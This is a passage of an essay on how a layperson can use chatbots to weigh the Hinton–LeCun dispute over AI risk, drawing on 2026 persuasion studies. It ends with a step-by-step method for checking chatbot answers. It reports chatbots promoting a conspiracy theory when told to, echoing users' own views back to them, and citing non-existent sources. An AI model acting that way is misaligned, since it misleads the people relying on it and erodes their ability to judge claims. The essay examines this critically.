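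Two findings make this less alarming. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers randomly gave 3,160 people either a normal chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A third group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

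Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has carried over to the outside world. Neither point protects the pharmacist if she asks a chatbot to settle the dispute, because she has then chosen the kind of conversation that moved people by 21 points.

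### The maker's influence and the user's

The companies that make the best-known chatbots are parties to the dispute, and their mixed interests make their public statements hard to interpret. A company's training decisions can change what its chatbot will argue. Costello and colleagues instructed four models to promote a conspiracy theory. Claude, Gemini and Grok did so and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

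How much a chatbot changes people's minds also depends on which one they use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A more persuasive model isn't necessarily more accurate, so someone who comes away from Claude more convinced than a friend who used Grok may not have learned more.

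Dismissing everything a chatbot says because its maker is suspect would be a mistake. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning cut the change in belief by 28%, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

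ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus and had been instructed to stay truthful, so the warning left people further from expert opinion. The warning affected both Democrats and Republicans, although the same chatbot is unlikely to be biased against both. People who had read it also wrote more and argued back more, which would have looked like careful scepticism to an observer.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on the user's own opinion. Alexander writes that a chatbot asked for its opinion will at best decline to give one, and at worst will work out the user's view from earlier chats and "parrot it back". Suppose a chatbot with no information about the pharmacist's views would side with Hinton 70% of the time if he were the better guide and 40% of the time if he weren't. Its siding with him would have a likelihood ratio of 1.75, and would raise her probability that he is the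 better guide from 50% to 64%. If she had spent a month telling it how worried she was, and those figures became 90% and 80%, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 and the same answer would raise her probability only to 53%. She may well find the second answer more convincing, because it will fit what she already thinks.

### One more expert to choose

A layperson who asks a chatbot to settle the dispute still faces the novice/expert problem, because she now has three putative experts instead of two and has to decide how far to trust the new one. The chatbot does unevenly on Goldman's five sources of evidence. Its track record is excellent, but only for events a few months away. Its arguments will be fluent on either side, its agreement with other chatbots adds little, and its maker has a stake in the answer. Its nearest equivalent to a degree is its high test scores, which are as weak a sign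 of expertise on extinction as a doctorate in machine learning.

Levy would say that if she asks a chatbot which experts to believe, she is simply trusting a company, and he seems to be right. But she needs much less trust to use a chatbot for work she can check, just as she would let a pharmacy trainee fetch the reference books but not set the dose.

Some evidence supports this division. Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web access to rate the accuracy of 95,707 statements from their conversations, and they cite earlier work in which the system agreed closely with human fact-checkers. Fact-checkers can establish whether a paper contains a figure of 69%, but not whether AI will escape human control. The debate experiment by Rahman and colleagues also supports asking a chatbot for the case on each side rather than for its opinion.

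| What she asks for | How she can check the answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, or a percentage | She can't | It repeats the surveys, or her own view |
| An explanation of a technical idea | Compare it with a textbook or the original paper | It makes a disputed idea sound settled |
| The strongest case on each side | See whether that side's defenders make those arguments in print | One case is a straw man |
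| The cruxes | Look for forecasts on which the camps differ | Neither camp would accept them as cruxes |
| Sources to read | Open them | Some don't exist, or all of them lean one way |

### How she might go about it

Suppose she wants help with one part of the dispute, whether engineers will be able to keep control of more capable systems.

1. She starts a new conversation with any memory of earlier ones switched off, and doesn't mention which man she finds more convincing. She writes down her own estimate of AI risk first.
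2. She asks for the best case for Hinton's position and the best case for LeCun's, limited to four factual claims each, with a dated source for every claim. The limit is there because she has to check them all, and because a flood of claims persuades people whether or not it is accurate.
3. She opens each source. If a claim on Hinton's side depends on a survey figure that isn't in the survey, she crosses it out. If one on LeCun's side depends on his comparison of AI with aircraft, she should be able to find the report of his talk in Seoul.
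4. She asks what each side's best critic would say about the claims that are left, and what important facts the list omits. This is her main protection against a selection of true statements, since checking sources won't reveal one.
5. She asks which events before 2030 the two sides would forecast differently, and who has published the forecasts. A useful answer would include the 2023 project's question about models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.
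6. She repeats the request in two more conversations, saying in one that she is sure Hinton is right and in the other that she is sure LeCun is. She distrusts any argument that turns up only when it suits the opinion she has professed. Some differences will be chance, so she looks for large ones.
7. She puts the same request to another company's chatbot and reads the answer for claims and objections that the first one left out. She ignores the fact that the two agree about the rest.

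She then writes down her estimate again. If it has changed a lot, she should be able to name the checked claim that changed it and say whether the other side expected that claim to be true. If she can't, the most likely explanation is that the chatbot is very persuasive, and she should return to her original estimate.
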